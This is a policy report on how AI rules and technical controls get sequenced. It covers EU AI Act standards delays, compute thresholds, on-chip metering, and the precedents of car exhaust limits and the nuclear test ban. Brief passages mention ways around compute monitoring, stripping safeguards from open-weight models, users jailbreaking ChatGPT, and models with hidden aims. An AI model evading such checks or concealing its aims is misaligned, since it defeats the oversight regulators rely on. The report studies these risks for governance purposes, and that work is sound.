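# Sequencing Technical Controls and AI Governance Rules

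## Rules, controls and the order in which they are made

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on technology. A law can require a company to label AI-generated images, report how much computing power it used, or show that a model is safe, but someone then needs technical tools to comply or to check compliance. Lawmakers often write these requirements years before or after engineers build the tools.

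The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the technical standards for complying with it were ready. The Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies were supposed to learn how to comply from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a firm a presumption of compliance if it follows them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but less than a month before then the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason in the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation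 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Should the EU have waited for the standards before it wrote the duties? More generally, how far should lawmakers limit rules to what someone can already verify and enforce, and how can engineers build the missing mechanisms while lawmakers draft the rules?

### Rules without controls, and controls without rules

A rule is a duty or a prohibition. It may appear in a statute, a treaty or, in a weaker form, a company's published commitment about its own conduct. A control is a technical mechanism that makes an AI system, its developer or its hardware comply with a rule, or shows whether they do. Examples include a filter that blocks certain outputs and a counter on a chip. Verification means that someone other than the party concerned checks a claim of compliance, so even a developer's honest report on itself does not count. Enforcement covers two things that people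 often confuse: preventing a breach by technical means, as when a chip stops running when it lacks a licence, and penalising a breach by legal means, as when a court imposes a fine.

Legal enforcement can work without any technical control. The AI Act bans some practices outright, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the top fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In July 2026 the EU added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A business that uses an AI system to make such images breaks the ban, and an authority can prove the breach from the images, messages and witnesses, as it would any other breach.

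The same ban demands more of the companies that supply the systems. A supplier breaks it by selling a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" against that. The European Union's lawmakers listed refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as possible measures, and tied adequacy to the state of the art. Lawyers call such wording a feasibility clause, because it limits a duty to what technology can currently do. Enforcing the ban against users therefore requires only investigators, but much of its force against suppliers depends on how well the available filters work.

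Controls also exist without rules that require them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty mechanisms for governing inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests, and reports that fifteen are already based on commercial technology in production at a major provider. The main legal thresholds count only the compute, or processing power, used in training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic), and a US order revoked in January 2025 set its threshold at 10^26. Neither attached any duty to inference, so a provider could switch off most of those fifteen mechanisms without breaching a threshold rule.

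### Why a control may be missing

Sometimes a rule would require a technical control that nobody knows how to build. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in proposals to make every AI system explain its decisions. Existing methods struggled with the most advanced systems, researchers disagreed about which method was right, and requiring explanations could make a model less accurate. The paper also raised doubts about text watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark writing as machine-made, because experts disputed whether anyone could make them reliable. Funding may speed up work on an unsolved scientific problem, but it can't guarantee a solution by a particular date.

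In other cases the principle is clear but the engineering remains to be done. On-chip compute metering would put a counter inside an AI chip to record how many operations it performs, so that a developer could not hide a training run above a legal threshold. Chips have enough space for this, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One proposed design uses security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, and ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia's engineers built them for debugging, and anyone who can use the chip's firmware interfaces can access them. A tamper-resistant version had no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it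 would take another four years for enough chips in use to carry it.

The missing piece can also be an organisation. Guha and colleagues found no US agency with the position or the resources to audit AI systems, and if private auditors do the work, somebody has to make sure that they are independent and accurate. Europe had a similar problem. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, lawmakers cited the late creation of national authorities, along with the late standards, as a reason for delay. A complete set of standards would not have solved the problem with the authorities.

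The Stanford essay sorts these obstacles under two names. *Technical feasibility* is "the availability of consensus technical and engineering solutions" that a proposal needs; *institutional feasibility* is the government's capacity to develop the proposal and carry it out. Unsolved science and unfinished engineering are both failures of technical feasibility. The word "consensus" adds something, though. Engineers can already compute several measures of fairness, and some of those measures cannot all hold at once. A control for fairness may therefore be missing because nobody with authority has chosen among the candidates, and more engineering will not make that choice. (The "alignment problem" of the title is a play on the worry that AI systems may not pursue human goals. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation can miss its goals as well, either because a rule does not address the harm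 that prompted it or because it serves one value at the expense of another.)

Their discussion of disclosure duties shows that even what looks like the lightest form of regulation, in which a company gathers information and publishes it, must be both technically and institutionally feasible. Some of the information may be technically impossible to gather. Under US federal guidelines, for example, developers should "outline potential impacts or risks" of a project in advance, which they can do only if they can foresee them. A large platform may also make millions of predictions a day, so the burden of explaining each one could far outweigh the benefit. Institutionally, an agency has to know what information to request, and it needs auditors or whistleblowers to catch false statements and omissions.

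The essay's best evidence is the US government's attempt to disclose its own use of AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. An earlier inventory, the precursor to the order, had taken about 30 Stanford students more than a year. The agencies lacked staff, a shared definition of AI and someone to settle borderline cases, none of which required an invention. This episode is still relevant, though the essay's verdicts on particular technologies date from 2023 and will have aged.

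### Three orders and their risks

Lawmakers can adopt a duty before the control exists (rules first), wait until someone has shown that the control works (controls first), or develop both in parallel. Each order has its own typical failure.

A rule made before the controls it depends on can create a duty that nobody can enforce. Reporting duties based on compute thresholds come close to this. In the hardware paper, Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical means of checking a developer's figures or whether the developer had declared every relevant training run. The duty to report still has some value, because a leaked document can expose a lie, but honest developers bear the cost of complying while a dishonest one probably runs little risk. Some lawmakers knowingly accept this danger when they pass technology-forcing rules, which demand more than current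 technology can deliver in the hope that industry will develop what is missing.

Developing controls first risks a long period without protection. If a rule on training compute had to wait for tamper-resistant metering, the estimate above implies a wait of five and a half to eight years, assuming chip firms start at once. They may not, because the companies best able to build a control are often the ones the rule would bind, and they have little reason to hurry.

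The EU nearly chose this order for its high-risk duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas describes the choice in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission had proposed that the duties apply only after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available, and at most six or twelve months after that. Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this plan, which could have let late standards delay the duties, and set fixed dates instead. The duties will now apply on those dates even if the standards are not ready, so the danger is again that companies will not know how to meet them.

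Developing rules and technical controls in parallel is often the right approach, but drafters tend to build the rule around whichever mechanism is furthest along, or whichever quantity can already be counted, and this may be the wrong one. Training compute is easy to count, but Ansari points out that a developer can also gain capability at inference, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. The first model is above the EU's threshold and the second is well below it, though they can do the same thing. The loophole does not depend on the exact numbers.

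Hiring software offers an example from outside AI law. Under US guidance, an employer selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. Guha and colleagues recount that many companies made this rule of thumb the target for their algorithms. Companies often meet it by deleting any data that correlates closely with a protected trait, which can include the best predictor of job performance. The software then meets the target but may judge applicants less accurately than before.

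### A scale for readiness

The seriousness of each risk depends on how far the control is from being ready for use. Engineers have long expressed this with technology readiness levels, which NASA developed. The levels run from 1, where researchers have only observed a basic principle, to 9, where a complete system has been proven in operation. Nine levels are more than most policy debates can use, and in the hardware paper Ansari groups them into four steps. *Beyond Training* uses the same four steps and adds rough time spans.

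| Step | Technology readiness levels | State of the control | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist | None |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering remains, but no fundamental research | 2 to 3 years |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, with no working prototype | 5 to 10 years |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear path to a product | No estimate |

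Cloud companies' billing records, which show who used how many chips for how long, can already be used to monitor compute. Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute could be deployed in the near term. The checks are simple, but a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others, and the providers have no shared system for detecting this. On-chip metering still requires R&D, and the estimate for it, five and a half to eight years, fits the span in the table.

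In *Beyond Training*, the top rating, "currently deployable", means that the underlying commercial technology is in use, but a regulator may still be unable to rely on it. Each rating also applies only to a particular adversary. Working with cooperative operators, researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody had systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work, so Ansari rates it as currently deployable with cooperative operators and near-term with hostile ones. For inference, none of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) can remove its built-in safeguards.

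The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. For *Beyond Training*, a second rater rescored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With such a small sample, it seems wise to treat any rating as accurate to within about one step.

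### Why law and engineering fall out of step

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and the last high-risk duties will apply in August 2028. By the figures in Ansari's hardware paper, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. If that pace held from 2024 to 2028, the largest runs would grow some 250-fold while the law took effect. The Act's 10^25 threshold would not rise automatically, though the EU can update it.

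Part of the difference in speed is procedural. A company can change its product when its managers agree, while a law needs a parliament, several governments and rounds of consultation. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson identifies a deeper cause, which is that the benefits of an innovation are typically concrete, immediate and enjoyed by identifiable people, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared by everyone. A new technology therefore has supporters from the start, but regulators usually begin work only once it is in wide use. Writers on technology policy call this lag the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses it together with the Collingridge dilemma, an older idea that has shaped much of the thinking about when to regulate.

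AI capabilities change quickly because customers pay for them, but controls can take longer to engineer than laws take to pass. The EU took three years to go from proposing the AI Act to adopting it, while a tamper-resistant chip meter would need at least five and a half years to come into wide use.

The older idea comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge. His best-known line, which appears in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". While a technology is young, society can still change it but knows too little about its harms to decide what to change or to justify the effort. Once the harms are clear, people have invested in the technology and arranged their lives and businesses around it, so they resist changing it.

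Collingridge's dilemma concerns knowledge of harms, but it gets worse where controls are missing, because early on lawmakers may lack the means of control as well. For example, a few firms now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a meter designed into their products would reach most of the market. Manufacturing will spread, and Ansari warns that this will take about as long as developing the meter. By the time there is proof that metering is necessary, it may no longer be possible.

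Still, the dilemma describes a tendency, and there are many exceptions. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that governments had managed several kinds of risk well. A new factory process may be unfamiliar, but if it emits a known pollutant, regulators already understand the harm. Nuclear power stations and airlines are complicated, but precaution became routine because there are few operators and accidents are widely feared. Risky experiments often depend on public money, which a government can suspend. Parson cautions that a few decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence about very rare ones. He also places AI in the difficult group, among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities and a regulator can easily target the wrong one.

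Collingridge proposed ways out of the dilemma, although Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, avoid dependence on a few very large installations, and prefer decisions they can later correct. Parson's advice is similar but more interventionist. Where waiting for better knowledge could lead to serious harm, he would have governments adopt controls early, accept that some will turn out too strict, and keep the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them. He admits that somebody would have to make those adjustments quickly and competently, so some authority would pass from elected legislatures to technical agencies.

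## Car exhaust limits and the nuclear test ban as precedents

In 1970, the US Congress set limits on car exhaust that no carmaker yet knew how to meet, and it let the regulator postpone them if the technology was not ready in time. This is close to what Parson recommends, and it became the standard example of setting rules before the technology exists. The nuclear powers had taken the opposite course in 1958, when they asked scientists to design a monitoring network before diplomats began to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. The test ban is probably the longest attempt to work out technical controls before agreeing on rules.

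### Exhaust limits that no carmaker could meet

By the late 1950s, the inventor Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. When a Los Angeles County official wanted to require control devices on new cars, the county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", as the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts. Federal laws of 1965 and 1967 also tied limits to existing technology. Carmakers therefore had a reason not to perfect a device. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay one, and they settled.

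On 31 December 1970, the U.S. Congress set limits on car exhaust before carmakers had the technology to meet them. Its amendments to the Clean Air Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from the 1971 average by the 1976 model year. A company could not sell a car without a certificate of conformity, and breaches carried a penalty of up to $10,000 per car. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, acknowledged that Congress was asking industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

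The law also had what one senator called an escape hatch. From 1972 a manufacturer could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend a limit for one year, and the agency's head had 60 days to decide. He could agree only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to meet the limit, the company had shown that the technology was unavailable, and a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that it was available. If he granted the suspension, he had to set interim limits as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

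Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972 to have the limits delayed, and William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all in May. He had little evidence to work with, since only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits and none had run the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay within them. The EPA therefore predicted a car's later emissions by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford it used factors of about 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy had used 2.5. General Motors had chosen a different kind of catalyst, so the EPA calculated what a General Motors engine would emit with a converter that others had tested mainly on Fords. The Academy had found that the necessary technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger companies might meet the limits by 1975 if drivers replaced their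 converters and could buy low-lead fuel.

The companies sued and won a partial victory in February 1973 with the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the majority, agreed that a regulator may rely on technology that does not exist yet, as long as it can defend its method of prediction. He found that the EPA had not done so. He then compared the two mistakes the agency could make. An EPA official had argued that it was safer to refuse a delay wrongly than to grant one wrongly, since the agency could always relax the limits later. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would punish the leader. Ford seemed to be ahead of its rivals, and if it retooled for the strict limits and General Motors failed, the government would probably relax them, leaving Ford with cars that drove worse than its competitors'. (Companies that prepared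 on time for the EU's high-risk duties have a similar complaint.)

Leventhal also doubted the law's threat to shut down the car industry. About one American job in seven depended on cars, so nobody believed that the EPA would do it. The Academy estimated that a year's delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Leventhal sent the case back and gave the EPA 60 days to decide again. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought that judges should not assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let companies and scientists challenge its method before it decided.

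Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. Time reported that the interim limits for 1975 were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about four times the limits they replaced. White (1973), in *The auto pollution muddle*, called the decision a compromise that all parties promptly condemned.

Even so, the interim limits were strict enough to make carmakers adopt the converter. General Motors said in 1973 that putting catalysts on its 1975 models was out of the question, but by March 1975 it had them on 85% of its cars, according to a Science article that Muskie entered into the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975). Across the industry, the share of cars with catalysts rose from zero in 1974 models to more than 80% in 1975 models. The converter also paid for itself, because engineers who had been detuning engines to reduce emissions could tune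 them for efficiency again once a catalyst cleaned the exhaust.

The final limits took much longer. Congress postponed them in 1974 and again in 1977. The EPA's official timeline, *Milestones*, says the 1974 delay moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978. The Science article gives 1977 and says carmakers were asking for one more year, so the timeline may combine two delays.

| Pollutant | Limit set under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | Limit after the 1977 changes | Model year | Slippage |
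|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 | 5 years, at a looser limit |

New cars first met the amended limits in 1981. Most of them had three-way catalysts, which use an oxygen sensor and a computer to treat all three pollutants at once. The original nitrogen oxide limit returned 18 years after its first deadline. The EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) lists 0.4 grams as the federal standard for 1994.

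### Why forcing worked on cars

Catalytic converters went unused for more than a decade while rules depended on a finished device being available, but most new cars had one within five years of the 1970 law. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but given how carmakers behaved in the 1960s, they seem unlikely to have moved so fast unprompted.

Congress also demanded less than Muskie's rhetoric suggests. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that companies can meet with technology that is not yet in wide commercial use but has worked in experiments or pilot projects. On the readiness scale, the oxidising catalyst of 1970 was near-term, since engineers understood the chemistry but still had to make the catalyst durable, cheap and fit for mass production. Controlling nitrogen oxides at the same time was harder, and Congress relaxed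 both the limit and the deadline for that pollutant.

Anyone with the right equipment could measure a car's emissions. The EPA prescribed a test procedure that produced a figure in grams per mile, and Congress let companies choose how to meet the limit. The law could therefore stay in place despite several wrong predictions about which device would succeed. It also helped that a few firms made most of the cars and needed a certificate for every model, so the EPA could deal with the whole industry in one two-week hearing. The agency subpoenaed catalyst makers too, who had an interest in showing that their products worked. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, the historian Lee Vinsel treats these hearings and assessments as a way of producing knowledge for carmakers and their suppliers as well as the regulator.

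Regulators had to solve part of the problem themselves, because lead in petrol ruins a catalyst and carmakers could not change what filling stations sold. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make fuel with almost no lead generally available by July 1974.

The power to delay let the EPA keep pressure on carmakers without closing factories, and Leventhal argued that a safety valve makes a strict rule easier to defend. But after the first delay carmakers kept asking for more, and by 1975 they wanted a five-year freeze. A study by Columbia, Harvard and MIT made a respectable case for postponing the final limits, arguing that companies would otherwise commit themselves to catalysts and have no money left for cleaner engines. A former EPA official replied that carmakers had been promising a better engine since the 1950s.

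### A monitoring network before a treaty

In the nuclear test ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union argued openly about whether the ban or the controls to verify it should come first. The Soviet Union initially wanted the ban first because it feared that foreign inspectors would spy. The United States wanted the controls first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how Moscow gave way in 1957. In July 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. The two governments still disagreed about its purpose. The Soviets saw it as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw it as an inquiry into whether a treaty was feasible.

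The experts held 30 sessions and, according to Physics Today, found underground explosions the hardest to detect. Bombs in the air or the sea can be detected by their sound waves, and bombs in the air also by radio signals and radioactive debris. A deeply buried bomb produces only seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up, while an earthquake should first pull it down at some stations. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

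The number of stations needed depended on the size of the smallest bomb they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. In August the conference recommended a system based on his plan. It would leave an estimated 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to visit, but the experts did not settle who could order a visit.

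Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958, and within ten weeks the Americans were questioning the Geneva network. Their latest underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, suggested that far more earthquakes than expected resembled an explosion of a given size, and that background noise often hid the first movement of the ground. The Americans now said the network would reach its 90% target only for events of about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 700 to 3,000 earthquakes might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 if it set the bomb off in a large enough cavern.

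Much of this proved too pessimistic. Only two of the eight underground explosions in the Hardtack II series had produced usable seismic data. Romney estimated that 100 to 500 of the earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions were in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s seismologists thought the true number was about zero. Latter's cavern works in principle, but by 1965 an American project to test the idea had exceeded its $3.2 million estimate without starting to build the cavity.

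The two sides came close to a partial solution in 1960, when the US proposed to ban only underground tests that registered above seismic magnitude 4.75. American experts converted explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, into magnitude *m* with the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which puts the threshold at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons for the test site in Nevada and only 2.5 for the main Soviet site, where the rock transmits seismic waves better. The same magnitude limit would therefore have allowed the United States to test explosions about four times as large as the Soviet Union could, and neither government knew it. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests, and it would not agree to a quota of inspections.

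The US and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections. In 1961 the US wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. By the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev would allow two or three. Richards and Zavales observe that governments kept asking scientists whether a monitoring network was good enough, which is a political question. Nobody had agreed in advance on what counted as good enough, so every new doubt about the science could reopen the negotiation. Better seismology might not have saved the treaty, because Kennedy would still have lacked the Senate votes for a comprehensive ban even if he and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections.

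In August 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The treaty has no verification system, so each side relied on its own instruments, known as national technical means. The negotiators had limited the ban to tests that each side could detect without the other's help. This worked for public health, since radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but it did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

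Seismologists developed the missing control soon afterwards. In the early 1960s they found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do, often five to ten times stronger, even when the two look alike by other measures. By the late 1960s this comparison gave the US the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have done about ten times better than that. Some of the progress came from funding prompted by the scare. US support for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year before 1960, and a government panel responded to the doubts with budgets of about $18 million, most of which Washington funded. The rest of the progress came from practice, because after 1963 seismologists had real underground tests to study every week.

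### Twenty years of rehearsal

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countcould jointly detect and identify seismic events (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). The group lasted for 20 years, including long periods when nobody was negotiating a ban. Its members designed a shared network, ran a trial of it and revised the design. *GSETT 3*, a planning paper for the group's third global trial, describes the trial as a test, under realistic operating conditions, of how fast countries could collect, distribute and process the data.

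Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994, a month after the UN General Assembly unanimously backed them, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The mandate required negotiators to take the group's work into account and to set up one working group on verification and another on legal questions. Lawyers and seismologists therefore worked at the same time, though the seismologists had started 18 years earlier. The third trial was producing results while the diplomats drafted the treaty. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) presented the trial's lessons for the treaty's monitoring system in January 1996, and the UN adopted the text that September.

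The treaty's network has 170 seismic stations, about as many as experts recommended in 1958. Fifty of them report continuously, and those fifty alone detect more than planners in 1960 expected from all 170. Other stations monitor sound waves in the air and sea and sample the air for radioactive material. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017.

The treaty has still not entered into force. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, but 44 named states must all ratify the treaty, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. In the meantime, a preparatory commission runs the monitoring stations. It can report a suspicious event but can't send inspectors to the site until the treaty takes effect. Good verification removed one objection to the ban, but governments that did not want to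 give up testing had others.

### A ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no monitoring body. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history, hiding much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Member states spent years drafting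 a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001 and the convention still has none.

Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1963 test ban has a verification clause, but parties to the test ban largely kept to it. The difference is that outsiders can detect violations of the test ban more easily. Fallout from an atmospheric explosion drifts across borders, while a fermenter full of anthrax looks like one that is making vaccine.

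### When the precedents would apply to AI

Technology forcing could work for an AI rule if a regulator can measure the result. An image watermark might qualify, because a laboratory can crop and compress a thousand marked images and count how many a detector still recognises. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model has hidden aims, so a regulator enforcing a rule against them could not tell which companies complied, or whether a company that asked for more time deserved it.

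The control should also exist at least as a prototype, and it has to keep working when users try to disable it. The National Research Council notes that the engine adjustments of the early 1970s worsened performance and fuel economy, so some drivers tampered with them. A driver who disabled a device increased the pollution from one car, whereas anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, can publish the altered copy for everybody. Carmakers also couldn't sell their cars without the EPA's certificate. Regulators have that kind of leverage over a large AI company but hardly any over an anonymous developer.

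The exhaust limits took effect five or six years late. Leventhal could accept the first year of delay because it added little pollution and interim limits stayed in place. Delaying labels on synthetic images might do similarly little harm. Delay would be a poor choice for a danger that could do irreversible harm in its first year, and the carmakers' record suggests that a regulator who grants one delay should expect requests for more.

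The test-ban approach depends on a signal that outsiders can detect or that governments will let them collect. Large training runs produce such a signal in a data centre's power use, at least when the operator does not disguise the work. The engineers who design controls for an AI treaty would also need governments to agree on how much certainty is enough, and to do so before the first awkward data come in. The experts of 1958 never had such an agreement.

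Seismologists had an advantage over AI engineers because the signal they needed to detect stayed the same. A one-kiloton bomb in a given kind of rock shook the ground in 1996 just as it would have in 1958, so every year of research brought them closer to their target. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If a group spent 20 years perfecting a monitor for large training runs, dangerous systems might no longer need such runs by the time the monitor was finished.

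## The EU's high-risk AI rules and their missing standards

By the time diplomats drafted the comprehensive test ban, seismologists had been rehearsing its monitoring system for 18 years. The European Union gave its engineers a much shorter head start. In May 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and supervises their application, asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards behind the AI Act. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act and adopted it about a year later. The standards were due by April 2025, and companies were to comply with the high-risk duties from August 2026. The EU was developing the Act and its standards in parallel, but work on the standards fell behind.

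### How a standard leads to presumed compliance

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set general technical requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, use suitable data, keep documents and logs, inform the businesses that use the software, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not give a figure for accuracy or a test for oversight.

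This vagueness is deliberate. In EU product law, legislators make the requirements just specific enough to bind companies and leave the tests, metrics and working methods to harmonised standards, as the policy researcher Hadrien Pouget explained in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist* (2023). For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from 2021 and includes people from companies, universities and non-governmental organisations.

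A draft standard goes from the committee to a public enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested parties can comment, and then normally to a formal vote. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the European Commission reviews whether it matches the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance begins only then, and it extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission noted when it amended its request to the standards bodies. A company that followed a standard on record-keeping, for example, would still have to prove by other means that its system was accurate.

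Companies can comply without using the standards, but they must typically show that their own method protects people at least as well, and they can't know in advance whether an assessor will agree.

For some manufacturers, a missing standard also rules out the cheaper way to get a product approved. Several EU product laws let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards assess its own product instead of hiring an outside assessor, called a notified body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 allows this only when harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can write to fill gaps, cover every AI requirement. Otherwise the manufacturer needs a notified body, and member states have been slow to designate those too.

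### Pouget's warning

In January 2023, four months before the Commission's request, Pouget argued that nobody knew how to make neural networks (the technique behind most recent advances in AI) reliably respect people's safety and rights, or even how to test whether they do. He thought engineers were omitting precautions because none existed, not to save money, and that a standards committee was unlikely to find what the world's leading engineers could not.

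The argument about testing matters more for a standard. A neural network learns from data in ways its designers don't expect. It may identify an animal by the background of the photograph, or rely on pixel patterns that people cannot see. Researchers discovered the pixel problem only because somebody thought to look for it, and a standard can list tests only for failures that its writers have thought of. Pouget's example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tested and trained to refuse dangerous requests. Users got round this within hours.

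Pouget expected one of three results. The standards bodies, where industry has a lot of influence, might approve weak tests that dangerous systems could pass. They might produce vague standards, or none in time, and leave assessors and national authorities to decide case by case. Or the EU might accept that some systems could not meet the requirements and keep them off the market. He did not think this last result would be a failure, arguing that if a system cannot meet the minimum, companies should use a simpler one until researchers understand the complex ones better.

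He allowed that the existing tools might be good enough for narrow, low-risk uses, and that standards for monitoring, documentation and record-keeping would help authorities identify and remove problematic systems. Work on the standards has roughly followed this pattern so far. The one standard that CEN and CENELEC have completed covers how a company manages quality, while those for the technical properties of a system are late.

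A delay is weak evidence that a standard is impossible, though. Shortly after the EU adopted the Act, researchers at the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, blamed the delays on the difficulty of agreeing which standards to write and what each should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. A committee of companies, academics and campaigners can fail to agree on a feasible standard, but its members may also disagree because the science is unsettled. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay comes from each.

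### When the more accurate system is harder to oversee

The human oversight requirement shows why the committee's task is difficult. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The two articles can conflict if people cannot follow the decisions of the most accurate system available.

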